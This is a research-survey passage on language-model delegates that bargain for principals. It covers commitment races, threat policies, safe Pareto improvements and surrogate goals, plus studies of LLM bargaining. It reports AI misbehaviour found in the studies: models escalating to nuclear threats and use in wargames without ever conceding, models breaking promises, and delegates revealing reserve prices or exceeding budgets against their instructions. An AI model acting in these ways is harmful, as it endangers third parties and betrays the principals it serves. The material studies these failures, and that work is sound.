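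The principal may also benefit from fairness without wanting it for its own sake. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,152 people played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate. Some played with other people and some with language models that acted selfishly, cooperatively or fairly. The fair models balanced both sides' interests but slightly favored their own. Players exchanged messages first and knew whether they faced a machine. People cooperated with the fair models about as often as with other people, and less often with the selfish or always-cooperative models.

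Fairness can therefore earn better treatment than unconditional generosity. The fair models sometimes broke their promises, but the experiment does not show that breaking them caused people to cooperate, and it does not justify letting a delegate lie. The game also didn't involve haggling over a price, so it can't show how much a seller would gain from a fair delegate.

A developer has a stronger case for overriding the principal when the counterpart cannot protect itself. For example, a landlord's delegate might bargain with a tenant who has nowhere else to go and would accept almost any rent. The developer could limit what the delegate demands, much as it might refuse to let the delegate copy a principal's unreasonable attitude to risk. That argument is weak when both sides are companies with competent delegates.

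De Melo and colleagues recommend letting users customize their agents, partly because this may lead users to choose fairer rules. The delegate would then follow its principal's own norm, but the developer would still influence that norm by asking for it in advance. Someone who decides beforehand to refuse any offer below 200 points might prefer 140 when the only alternative is nothing. If time allows, the delegate should show the principal a final offer before refusing it as unfair.

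## When the delegate should bind itself and how it should meet threats

A policy of refusing unfair offers leads to better offers only if the counterpart knows about it and believes it. A delegate can make the policy believable by binding itself, for example by running on code that the counterpart can inspect and that never accepts less than a stated figure. A principal can do the same thing indirectly by sending a delegate tougher than they are.

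### Why each side wants to commit first

Suppose each delegate in the sale of the firm can either stay free or bind itself to accept no less than $70,000 of the $100,000 surplus. A free delegate that meets a bound one does best to accept the remaining $30,000. Two free delegates split the surplus equally.

| | Buyer's delegate stays free | Buyer's delegate binds itself to 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's delegate stays free | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
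| Seller's delegate binds itself to 70 | 70, 30 | 0, 0 |

A delegate bound to an equal split also gets nothing from a counterpart bound to 70, because their demands of 50 and 70 exceed the 100 available.

If neither side can see whether the other has bound itself, a delegate gains by binding itself as long as the chance that the other is bound is below 40 percent. When each side binds itself 40 percent of the time, neither can gain by changing that rate, 16 percent of sales fail, and each principal averages $42,000. If a seller would lose an extra $60,000 in a breakdown, its delegate gains by binding itself only if the chance that the other side is bound is below 18 percent.

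If commitments are visible, the first delegate to bind itself gets 70, so both sides hurry. This commitment race is risky because a delegate knows least at the start. If a seller's delegate binds itself to a price of $1.07 million and then learns that the buyer's limit is $1.06 million, it loses the sale even if the buyer's delegate has not bound itself. Both sides also lose if the buyer's delegate bound itself a minute earlier but the seller's delegate had not yet received the message.

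DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining, published in June 2026, separates what happens before and after each agent knows which program, or decision procedure, the other has committed to. Before that point, an agent can bind itself to a constraint, prepare by thinking longer, or open and close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments. Closing a channel can make sense for the seller's delegate, because the buyer's delegate gains from binding itself to 70 only if the seller's delegate finds out and gives way. If the buyer's delegate can see that the seller's delegate has stopped listening, it no longer has that reason to bind itself. But if both stop listening and then bind themselves, their demands may be incompatible.

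### Conditional and partial commitments

A delegate can make its commitment depend on the other side's. For example, it might demand 70 but accept 30 if the counterpart has unconditionally committed to demanding 70. This avoids a clash with a rigid counterpart but also rewards rigidity. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) shows that if each side thinks the other will probably use a yielding program, each does best with a rigid demand, and the two demands are then incompatible.

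A delegate could instead offer an equal split to anyone who will accept one and refuse anything below 50 from everyone else. A rigid counterpart then gets nothing, but so does the principal. As with unfair offers, the delegate can compromise by refusing at random. If it accepts 30 from a rigid counterpart 71 percent of the time, the counterpart averages slightly less than the 50 it would get from an equal split, and the principal averages about 21.

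A partial commitment fixes some things early and leaves the rest open. DiGiovanni's examples include writing strong norms of impartiality into a published specification of a model's behavior that outsiders can audit. A developer could do this long before any sale and let the delegate settle on a price once it knows more about the buyer.

Clashing commitments also need not destroy everything. A reader of DiGiovanni's post suggested a rule under which each side cuts the other down to what its own demand leaves over, then cuts by a further half of the gap between what it demanded and what it ends up with. Two sides that each demand 51 percent end up with 47 percent each. If one side demands 70 and the other 50, they get 30 and 10. Both do better than getting nothing, but the first side would have received 50 by asking for 50. The rule works only for something that the sides can divide and partly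 destroy, so it would not work for a firm.

DiGiovanni's model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information. Only two agents meet at a time, so reputation has no effect, and the model leaves out the developers' choices. It does not assume that the agents maximize expected utility, commit simultaneously, judge each other accurately or reach an equilibrium, so even very capable agents can clash. For today's delegates, full credibility is the most doubtful assumption, since an owner may be able to rewrite the delegate's instructions during the negotiation.

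### Four policies compared

| Policy | What it gains | What it risks | How a counterpart can exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bind | The delegate can always take the best deal still available | It gets only what a bound counterpart leaves | Bind first and offer little |
| Bind only to the principal's true limit | Nobody can talk the delegate into a deal worse than none | An outdated limit blocks good deals | Discover the limit and offer slightly more |
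| Refuse all threats | Threats become pointless for anyone who knows the policy | The principal suffers the harm if the other side goes ahead | Pass off a threat as an ordinary alternative |
| Bind, with a clause to renegotiate after a clash | The delegate can press for a good price and still recover | Both sides may bind themselves more often | Demand more, because a clash now costs less |

Binding the delegate to the principal's true limit is the safest starting point, because it excludes only deals that the principal would not want. It protects against mistakes like the one made by the delegate that agreed to pay far too much for a phone. But the delegate should follow the current limit, which can change. If the firm will run out of cash on Friday and the seller's limit falls to $300,000, a delegate still bound to $1.0 million would turn down $900,000. Binding can also do harm if the delegate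 presents a mere wish as a limit.

A delegate that refuses threats needs a definition of a threat. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, by Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), describes a threat as announcing harm that the other side would have no interest in causing except to get its way. A buyer who says they will buy a different firm is therefore not making a threat. In one of the paper's examples of a threat, a rival says it will spend $100 on negative ads unless a business owner leaves the local market.

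Suppose that leaving would cost the owner $300 and bring the rival $300, and that the ads would cost the owner $500. If the rival always carries out a threat that the delegate refuses, the rival gains on average by threatening when the delegate gives in more than a quarter of the time. A rival who knows that the delegate always refuses has no reason to threaten, but one who doesn't know or believe this may threaten and then run the ads, costing the owner $500. Against such rivals, always refusing is still better on average than always giving in if fewer than 60 percent of them would run the ads after a refusal.

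A renegotiation clause can backfire if it reduces the loss from a clash without eliminating it. Suppose that after a clash in the sale, the firm still has a 20 percent chance of selling at $1.05 million. A clash is then worth 10 to each side, and each side gains by binding itself if the chance that the other is bound is below 50 percent. If each binds itself half the time, both average 40, less than the 42 they averaged without the clause. If the chance of a sale after a clash is 70 percent, both always bind themselves and average 35. If the sale is certain, each gets 50, but a side that expects to win 70 would not agree to that clause.

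### Improving the outcome without agreeing who would have won

In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way around this disagreement, called a safe Pareto improvement. It is a change to how delegates play that leaves every principal at least as well off, however the original negotiation would have gone. For example, two parties about to fight over territory could avoid the war by telling their delegates to accept a lottery in which each party's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

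*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) includes a numerical example in which A and B each choose whether to hold firm or give way. B can also concede completely, which gives A a payoff of 8 and B a payoff of 0, but B would never choose this because giving way always gives B a higher payoff.

| Choices | Original payoffs (A, B) | Payoffs under the agreement (A, B) |
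|---|---|---|
| Both hold firm | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only A holds firm | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only B holds firm | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both give way | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Before they bargain, A and B agree to write down their choices, reveal them at the same time and then do what the agreement prescribes for that combination. If only A holds firm, B concedes completely and A pays B 3, which leaves A with 5 and B with 3. If both hold firm, a random draw gives them a 5 in 12 chance of the original clash and a 7 in 12 chance of 3 each, for an average of −2 each.

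Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the agreement doesn't change how the choices compare, and A and B should choose as they would have without it. Suppose each expects to hold firm while the other gives way. Each would reject a coin toss between the two one-sided results, because it pays 3 on average and each expects 5. Both can accept this agreement, because each still gets 5 if its expectation is right.

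The method assumes that players never make a move that is always worse than another, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption may not hold for a language model whose choices depend on how a question is worded.

Payments alone cannot produce such an improvement in the table for the sale. Unless both delegates bind themselves, the total is already 100, so one side can gain only if the other loses. Sauerberg and Oesterheld offer a different solution for such games, using an outsider. The seller and buyer agree that if both delegates bind themselves, the sale goes through anyway but the outsider gets the whole $100,000 gain. The two sides still get nothing from a clash, so they have no new reason to be bold. An outsider who expects a clash 16 percent of the time would pay up to $16,000 for this promise. If the two sides split that sum evenly, each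 one's average rises from $42,000 to $50,000. The outsider must have no influence on the talks, and the two sides should not learn the price until after the talks, because it would reveal how likely the outsider thinks a clash is.

### What renegotiation can guarantee

DiGiovanni and colleagues study delegates that are programs that can read each other's code. A renegotiating program first works out what both sides' default programs would do. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, each follows its default.

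In their example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting. One time slot is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 and 3, and a third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its principal's favorite, there is no meeting and both principals get zero. Renegotiating to the third slot gives each of them 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that adding a renegotiation procedure like this never lowers a player's expected payoff, as long as the player is certain of not being punished for it. The proof assumes that adding the procedure doesn't change what a player expects from the other side. But in the sale, the weak clauses did harm because both sides became bolder once they had less to lose from a clash.

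The programs still have to agree on which improvement to choose. In a more flexible version, each program announces a set of improvements it would accept, which can depend on the other's program, and a fixed rule chooses from the overlap. An outcome is efficient if neither side can do better without the other doing worse. Under similar assumptions, each side is guaranteed at least the payoff from its worst efficient outcome. In the scheduling example, that is 1 each. In the sale, every price between the two limits is efficient, so each side's worst efficient outcome is a price at its own limit, and the guarantee is worth no more than walking away. The guarantee helps more when even the least favorable efficient agreement is clearly better than a breakdown.

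Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 random two-player games, with between three and nine moves per player, to see how often safe Pareto improvements exist. In the table, a symbolic game is an arrangement like the one with written choices.

| Type of agreement | Games with an improvement | Games in which both sides can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Giving delegates altered goals, as proposed in 2022 | 6.4% | 6% |
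| Symbolic game | 9.0% | 8% |
| Symbolic game, with the option to destroy money | 10.6% | 8% |
| Symbolic game, with payments between the sides | 46.3% | 13% |

Payments make improvements far more common, but in most of the additional games with an improvement, only one side gains. The two sides would also prefer different improvements more often, in about 8 percent of all games with payments compared with 0.2 percent under the 2022 proposal. Because the payoffs were random, these results are useful for comparing methods but do not predict how often real negotiations would benefit.

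### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement designed for threats. The principal gives the delegate an extra goal that is harmless to the principal, so the other side can threaten that goal instead of something the principal values. In the negative ads example, the owner tells the delegate to treat the rival burning $100 of its own money as being just as bad as the rival spending $100 on the ads.

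Suppose the delegate gives in to either threat 40 percent of the time, with the same costs as before. If the rival threatens to run the ads, it gains 0.4 × $300 − 0.6 × $100 = $60 on average, and the owner loses 0.4 × $300 + 0.6 × $500 = $420. If the rival threatens to burn the money instead, it still gains $60, but the owner loses only $120, because burning the $100 does not harm the owner. Always refusing would cost the owner less than $120 on average only if fewer than 24 percent of rivals would carry out their threats anyway. Unlike refusal, the surrogate goal leaves the rival no worse off and does not require the owner to judge how strong the rival's position is.

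Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow such a goal. They used 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old. The researchers compared four methods:

- A single prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
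- Fine-tuning trained GPT-3.5 to respond to burning threats as it would to ordinary ones.
- A three-step procedure asked the model to detect a burning threat, translate it into the ordinary threat it replaced, and respond to the translation. Each step ran in a separate context.
- A variant of the three-step procedure used a model fine-tuned for the translation.

The separate contexts matter because a model may give in less often if its context shows that the threat is harmless. Each method was judged by how closely a model's rate of giving in to burning threats matched its original rate for ordinary ones. Fine-tuning matched best, the three-step procedure was a close second, and the single prompt did much worse. The order was the same across models, though GPT-3.5 often refused to translate and produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

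The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, where a model could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat, the procedure changed behavior by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9 points. The single prompt changed it by a little over 5 points when the model reasoned step by step and by more than 10 when it did not. That prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse on general ability tests, mostly because the model refused more questions, but did not lower GPT-4's scores.

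The models also reacted poorly to threats by default. In early trials, some seemed never to give in, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, until the researchers changed the instructions. A developer should check for both problems before adding a surrogate goal. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real delegate might answer negative ads with ads of its own. It is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

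### Whether the counterpart will threaten the surrogate

These experiments tested only the delegate's side. Nobody tested whether a rival would actually switch to burning money.

The rival has to believe that the delegate cares about the burned money. It has reason to doubt this, because once it has switched to threatening to burn money, the owner would gain by secretly telling the delegate to ignore such threats. Showing the rival the delegate's code helps only if the owner cannot replace that code afterward. DiGiovanni lists ways future AIs might make commitments that others can check, including fine-tuning an agent to have a surrogate goal and using tools to inspect a model's inner workings.

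Because both threats bring the rival $60, it may also ignore the surrogate goal out of incompetence or habit. The delegate can make burning more attractive by giving in to the threat of ads slightly less often. If it gives in 39 percent of the time, threatening ads brings the rival only $56. If the rival threatens ads anyway, the owner's average loss rises from $420 to $422. The adjustment must be larger if the ads would also bring the rival new customers. If those customers are worth $40, the delegate has to give in to the threat of ads less than a third of the time, and the owner loses about $433 if the rival threatens ads anyway. The chance of being ignored therefore reduces the benefit of a surrogate goal, but in this example being ignored costs the owner little.

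A more serious danger is that the goal attracts new threats, because anybody can burn their own money, whereas spreading false rumors about a business can lead to a lawsuit. A delegate should therefore respond to a threat to burn money only if the counterpart could credibly have made the harmful threat instead.

### How models behave in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models handle threats mainly in simulated international crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), an early study of five models, reported that all of them escalated in some form, in ways that were hard to predict.

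In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and privately chose what they would actually do. The table shows the share of each model's games in which its actions reached a given level.

| Model | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | Full strategic nuclear war |
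|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's full-scale wars happened because the simulation randomly replaced the model's choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident. In 95 percent of games, both sides used nuclear signals. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* describes this as both sides threatening nuclear strikes, but Payne's category also includes alerts and posturing.

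Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply, and conflict sped up when each side found the other credible. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing. Deadlines also seemed to matter. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, although the scenarios also differed in other ways. Developers should therefore test a negotiating delegate close to a deadline as well as at the start of talks.

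Models threatened and used nuclear weapons much less often in single decisions. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend one of five actions in 76 crisis scenarios. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent (ERNIE) to 23 percent (GLM). Every model recommended using them in less than 2 percent of answers, and Claude never did.

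Part of the gap comes from counting games instead of decisions, since Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. But a 2 percent chance on every turn would lead to nuclear use in only about 27 percent of games, far below what Payne found. The back-and-forth between opponents, the design of the game and the different models could all have contributed to the rest of the gap.

The recommendations were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, the models gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The country being advised affected how often models chose a nuclear option more than added sentences about a threat to its survival and a possible nuclear strike did. Models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers for North Korea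 and 10 percent for the United States, while the added sentences increased how often a model chose one by at most about 8 percentage points.

In an informal test of newer models, Fitoussi (2026, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*) also found that the enemy's nationality could change a model's decision. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to decide whether to save 1,000 of its own civilians with a strike that would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. It attacked in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Iranian. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern, so results for one model may not hold even for others from the same company.

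These simulations are weak evidence of how often a delegate would make threats in a commercial negotiation. Every one of Payne's games produced a winner, which may reward escalation more than a negotiation would. The benchmark offered only fixed answers, with no private messages or conditional offers, and had no human answers for comparison. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options in a sample of arms control questions, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) warns against using the results to rank models for nuclear decision support.

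The cause of the escalation is also unknown. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame between two AI-led nuclear powers with a border dispute and calls for research into the question. In some wargames, a language model also decides what happens after each move, so its errors can be mistaken for the players' behavior. *Position* (Matlin, 2026) argues that such games are useful for exposing failures but cannot show that a model is safe to use. The failures already found are reason enough to require a delegate in a high-stakes dispute to get a person's approval before it makes a threat or carries one out.

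## How language models bargain without guidance on risk or fairness

If a principal says nothing about risk or fairness, the delegate negotiates with the habits its model already has. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, most unguided language models closed nearly every deal they could, but they often conceded more than they had to. Some older and smaller models also made deals that lost their principals money. A cautious delegate accepts a worse price to make a deal more likely, but many of the models' concessions did not make a deal more likely, so caution does not explain them.

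### People, models and Bayesian agents in one game

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares people, language models and purpose-built programs in the same trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every color. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player has a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for each other color. Players take turns proposing trades, three times each, and the others accept or refuse. If a blue chip is worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another, both gain when the first gives it to the second for a green chip.

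The 216 people played 144 games in groups of three. The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of GPT-4o, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro and groups of Bayesian agents. Both language models date from 2024, and newer ones have replaced them. The Bayesian agents were programs that assigned a probability to every value the other players might have, ruled out values that did not fit the players' answers, and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain. The table shows the share of the largest possible total gain that each kind of group achieved.

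| Players | Two colors | Three colors | Four colors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |

People and GPT-4o achieved similar totals in different ways. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and the other models in their group usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered, and the other players often refused.

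The totals do not show how much a principal could lose through this generosity. When all three players concede, each gets back from the others roughly what it gives away, but a delegate that concedes to a tougher counterpart gets back less. Qian and colleagues warn that such counterparts could exploit the models, but they did not put different kinds of players in the same game, so the size of the loss is unknown.

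Caution explains only part of this behavior. A cautious player might offer a generous trade to make sure somebody accepts it. But the models proposed losing trades more often than people did, and no attitude to risk justifies a losing trade unless the player expects to profit from the new chips later. The models also used up chips in early trades and then could not take better offers. Qian and colleagues suggest that training on cooperative conversations, a lack of feedback during the game and a learned dislike of unequal outcomes may all contribute, but they did not test these explanations. Prompting the models to compare several proposals before choosing one hardly helped.

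### Low reserve prices in an auction

An auction experiment gives better evidence of caution. In Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha's *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), sellers set a reserve price, the lowest price they would accept, between 0 and 100 before seeing any bids. If the highest bid reached the reserve, the item sold for the reserve or the second-highest bid, whichever was higher. A higher reserve could raise the price but could also prevent a sale. The researchers ran 40 copies each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 60 rounds and compared them with 40 people. All three models are now several generations old.

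Without guidance on risk, the models set average reserve prices of 16 (GPT-4o), 18 (Claude 3.7) and 23 (Claude 3.5), compared with 27 for people. Instructions to be risk-averse barely changed the models' prices, but instructions to seek risk raised them, so the models' default looked much like deliberate caution. Their low reserve prices cost them little because several bidders pushed up the price in most rounds. The models earned between 33.0 and 34.5 per round on average, while people earned 32.8.

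With only one bidder, as in the sale of the firm, only the reserve keeps the price up. GPT-4o set an average reserve of about 2 in one-bidder rounds. A risk-neutral seller would have chosen 42 or 63, depending on which of the experiment's two bid distributions applied. Even under the distribution with mostly low bids, a reserve of 2 earns about 1.5 on average, while a reserve of 42 earns 10.5. A seller with utility x^ρ would prefer a reserve of 2 only if ρ were about 0.12 or lower, which is far more cautious than square-root utility (ρ = 0.5).

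The models did not show such caution in the researchers' second task, in which a vendor orders newspapers before knowing how many customers will come. A cautious vendor orders fewer papers than would maximize average profit. Without guidance, the models ordered close to the profit-maximizing number, and they ordered fewer only when told to be risk-averse. No single value of ρ or α therefore describes their behavior in both tasks. They may have recognized the newspaper task as a textbook problem and applied its formula.

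### Losses that caution cannot explain

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with one another over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and homes. The models, all now old, ranged from GPT-3.5 to o3. Both sides knew the retail price, but only sellers knew the wholesale cost. Each buyer had one of five budgets. Buyers and sellers were told to get the best price and to refuse any deal beyond their limits.

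As buyers, the models exceeded their budgets at rates from 0.4 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 11.8 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, with o3 at 2.7 percent. As sellers, they went below cost at rates from 0.3 to 7.9 percent. Some buyers paid more than the retail price after revealing that their budget was 20 percent above it. A cautious buyer might pay extra to avoid losing a deal, but has no reason to pay more than the listed price. Some buyer-seller pairs kept haggling until the 30-round limit, even after the seller had stated a final price.

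Buyers with larger budgets also settled sooner, and their discounts were smaller by up to 9 percentage points. Part of that gap may arise because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price needs a discount to stay within it. The models may also have treated the budget as the product's value to the buyer. Suppose the buyer's delegate in the sale of the firm can make one offer, is risk-neutral, and thinks the seller's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $1.0 million and $1.1 million. If the buyer's own limit rises from $1.1 million to $1.16 million, the best offer rises from $1.05 million to $1.08 million. The higher offer makes sense if the firm is now worth more to the buyer, but it is $30,000 too high if the buyer merely has more cash.

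*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that language models revealed information too early and made poor opening offers. Four small OpenAI models, also since replaced, each played both sides of 100 house sales. The seller would accept as little as $225,000, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People given the same task settled at a median of $230,000, but GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000, which left the seller with no gain. Models playing the seller often revealed their lowest price early, against instructions. Caution alone would not produce such a lopsided result, because the same model played both sides, and two equally cautious bargainers would split the gain equally under Nash's solution.

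A cautious delegate should also concede more when its principal has poor alternatives or little time. Shah and colleagues varied both, but GPT-4.1-mini reached the same median price of $232,500 whether the seller's position was strong or weak. Removing the description of the house and nearby sales lowered the median to $225,000 in all six versions of the sale. These details changed neither side's limit, yet they affected the price more than bargaining power did.

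Knowing what the counterpart wanted did not help the models much either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-235B bargain over ten terms of a car purchase, including price, delivery and warranty, and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. Both models date from 2025. In one version, the seller was given a ranked list of the buyer's priorities. It identified them correctly in its written reasoning, but tended to give the buyer what they wanted without asking for anything in return.

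This information raised the buyer's average score from 0.65 to 0.72 and lowered the seller's from 0.45 to 0.40, on a scale where 0 is as good as walking away and 1 is the ideal deal. Talks failed in 22 percent of the 100 trials, compared with 13 percent when neither side had a list. The seller's loss and the extra failures are each small enough to be chance, but more talks should have succeeded if the seller had been conceding out of caution. The final price followed the first price proposed much more closely than it followed how much either side cared about price. Making both sides plan each trade as something to give and something to ask for did not make the deals more efficient.

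### Supply contracts against an equilibrium benchmark

Stronger models rarely make deals that lose money. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Newer models have since overtaken the strongest of the nine, which were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. A buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. The prompts also specified how much a gain would shrink with each round of delay.

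The researchers compared the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side plays its best strategy given its beliefs and updates those beliefs based on the other's offers. The table covers the 2,160 negotiations in the main experiment, where each model bargained against a copy of itself.

| Models | Agreement | Average rounds | Share of possible gain, ignoring delay | Deals that lose one side money |
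|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest tier | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Middle tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Lowest tier | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |
| Equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 0.0% |

The models agreed at a high rate but bargained inefficiently. When each extra round cut both sides' gains by 10 percent, they kept 75 percent of the possible gain, compared with 97 percent in equilibrium. The high agreement rate is also not evidence that they were cautious. Talks nearly always continued after an early offer was refused, so even a tough delegate could refuse with little risk and expect a deal in the end. GPT-5.2, for example, held out longer as a seller than the weaker GPT-5-mini did, and earned more.

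Most of the loss-making deals came from the only two models without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o-mini (36 percent of its negotiations) and Qwen2.5-14B (20 percent). Both sides had instructions in the prompt to refuse such deals. In about four out of five cases, the buyer paid more than its expected revenue, which is harder to calculate than the seller's costs. Liang and Xu recommend that software check both sides' profits before a weaker model can close a deal. This check would help a principal more than changing the model's attitude to risk.

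All nine models pulled the split toward equal shares. When delay hurt the buyer much more than the seller, the buyer's equilibrium share of the gain was about 13 percent, but the models gave the buyer 40 percent. When delay hurt the seller more, the buyer got 71 percent instead of the equilibrium 91 percent. This could be because the models follow a fairness norm or because they fail to work out how much bargaining power patience brings. Either way, a principal in a strong position loses money, while one in a weak position benefits.

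The companies' models also differed in which side they favored. When models bargained against themselves, buyers received an average of 40 percent of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. Qwen3-Max gave its buyers 91 percent. These averages did not predict the results when the strongest models from different companies bargained with each other. Gemini 3 Pro split the gain almost evenly with itself, but against the other two companies' strongest models it won 67 percent as a buyer and 48 percent as a seller. In the same matchups, Qwen3-Max won only 27 percent as a seller. A supplier that uses Qwen3-Max without guidance could therefore give away most of the gain, even though the model is one of the stronger ones in the study.

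### What TERMS-Bench measures beyond deal rate

When two language models bargain, a good result may reflect one side's skill or the other's weakness. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a simulated counterpart. Its test, TERMS-Bench, puts every model through the same 1,800 price negotiations. The researchers know the counterpart's limit, urgency and bargaining style, but the model has to infer them. In a third of the negotiations, no deal could suit both sides.

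TERMS-Bench has six main measures:

- the share of the surplus the model wins across all negotiations where a deal is possible
- how often it closes a deal in those negotiations
- the share it wins when it does close
- how often it agrees to a deal when none should happen
- how wrong its beliefs about the counterpart are
- how often it seriously breaks the rules, for example by going beyond its own limit

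The table shows six of the 13 models. Most were recent when the researchers tested them in spring 2026, but all now have successors. The researchers included GPT-4o-mini as an older model for comparison.

| Model | Possible deals closed | Share of surplus per deal | Share of surplus overall | Negotiations with serious violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% | 0.0% |
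| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53.5% | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% | 0.0% |

At these rates, Doubao would win an average of $52,200 of the $100,000 surplus in the sale of the firm, and Claude Opus 4.6 would win $69,400, even though Doubao had the highest deal rate. A simple script that gave up 30 percent of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer won 38.7 percent of the surplus overall, about twice as much as GPT-4o-mini.

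Grok 4.20 judged the counterpart most accurately but won only 60 percent of the surplus. Every model did worse when the counterpart's messages reliably indicated its style than when they revealed little about it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to models conceding too much to a friendly counterpart and reacting badly to pressure.

The simulated counterpart in TERMS-Bench is more patient than some real ones. It walks out only after several rounds, and only over an offer beyond its own limit. This makes holding out for a good price safer than it would be with a buyer who might get irritated and leave. A high score therefore does not show that a model can judge when a real negotiation is about to fail.

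### Telling caution from lack of skill

Caution should raise the deal rate and lower the share per deal, and boldness should do the reverse. GPT-4o-mini did worse than the newer models on both measures, which suggests a lack of skill. In a version of the test with business costs, it walked away from 66 percent of negotiations and lost money on 33 percent of the deals it closed. Making it bolder or more cautious would fix at most one of those problems.

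Doubao is a less obvious case because its deal rate was 0.6 percentage points higher than Claude Opus 4.6's, though its average share of each deal was a quarter smaller. If every deal brought exactly the average share, only a principal with a ρ below about 0.02 would prefer Doubao's results. Such extreme caution is an unlikely explanation. A habit of meeting halfway would fit better, since Doubao's average share is close to half.

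Giving a model more information can also show what limits its bargaining. Zhang and colleagues first told models the exact probability of each type of counterpart, then the actual type, and compared their results with those of a near-optimal program. GPT-4o-mini barely improved in either case, so it evidently could not use the information to make better offers. For Claude Opus 4.7, knowing the probabilities closed only 1 percent of the gap with the program, but knowing the actual type more than closed it. A cautious model might show this pattern because it concedes when unsure and pushes harder once it knows the counterpart's limit, but so might a skilled risk-neutral model, because anyone bargains better knowing that limit.

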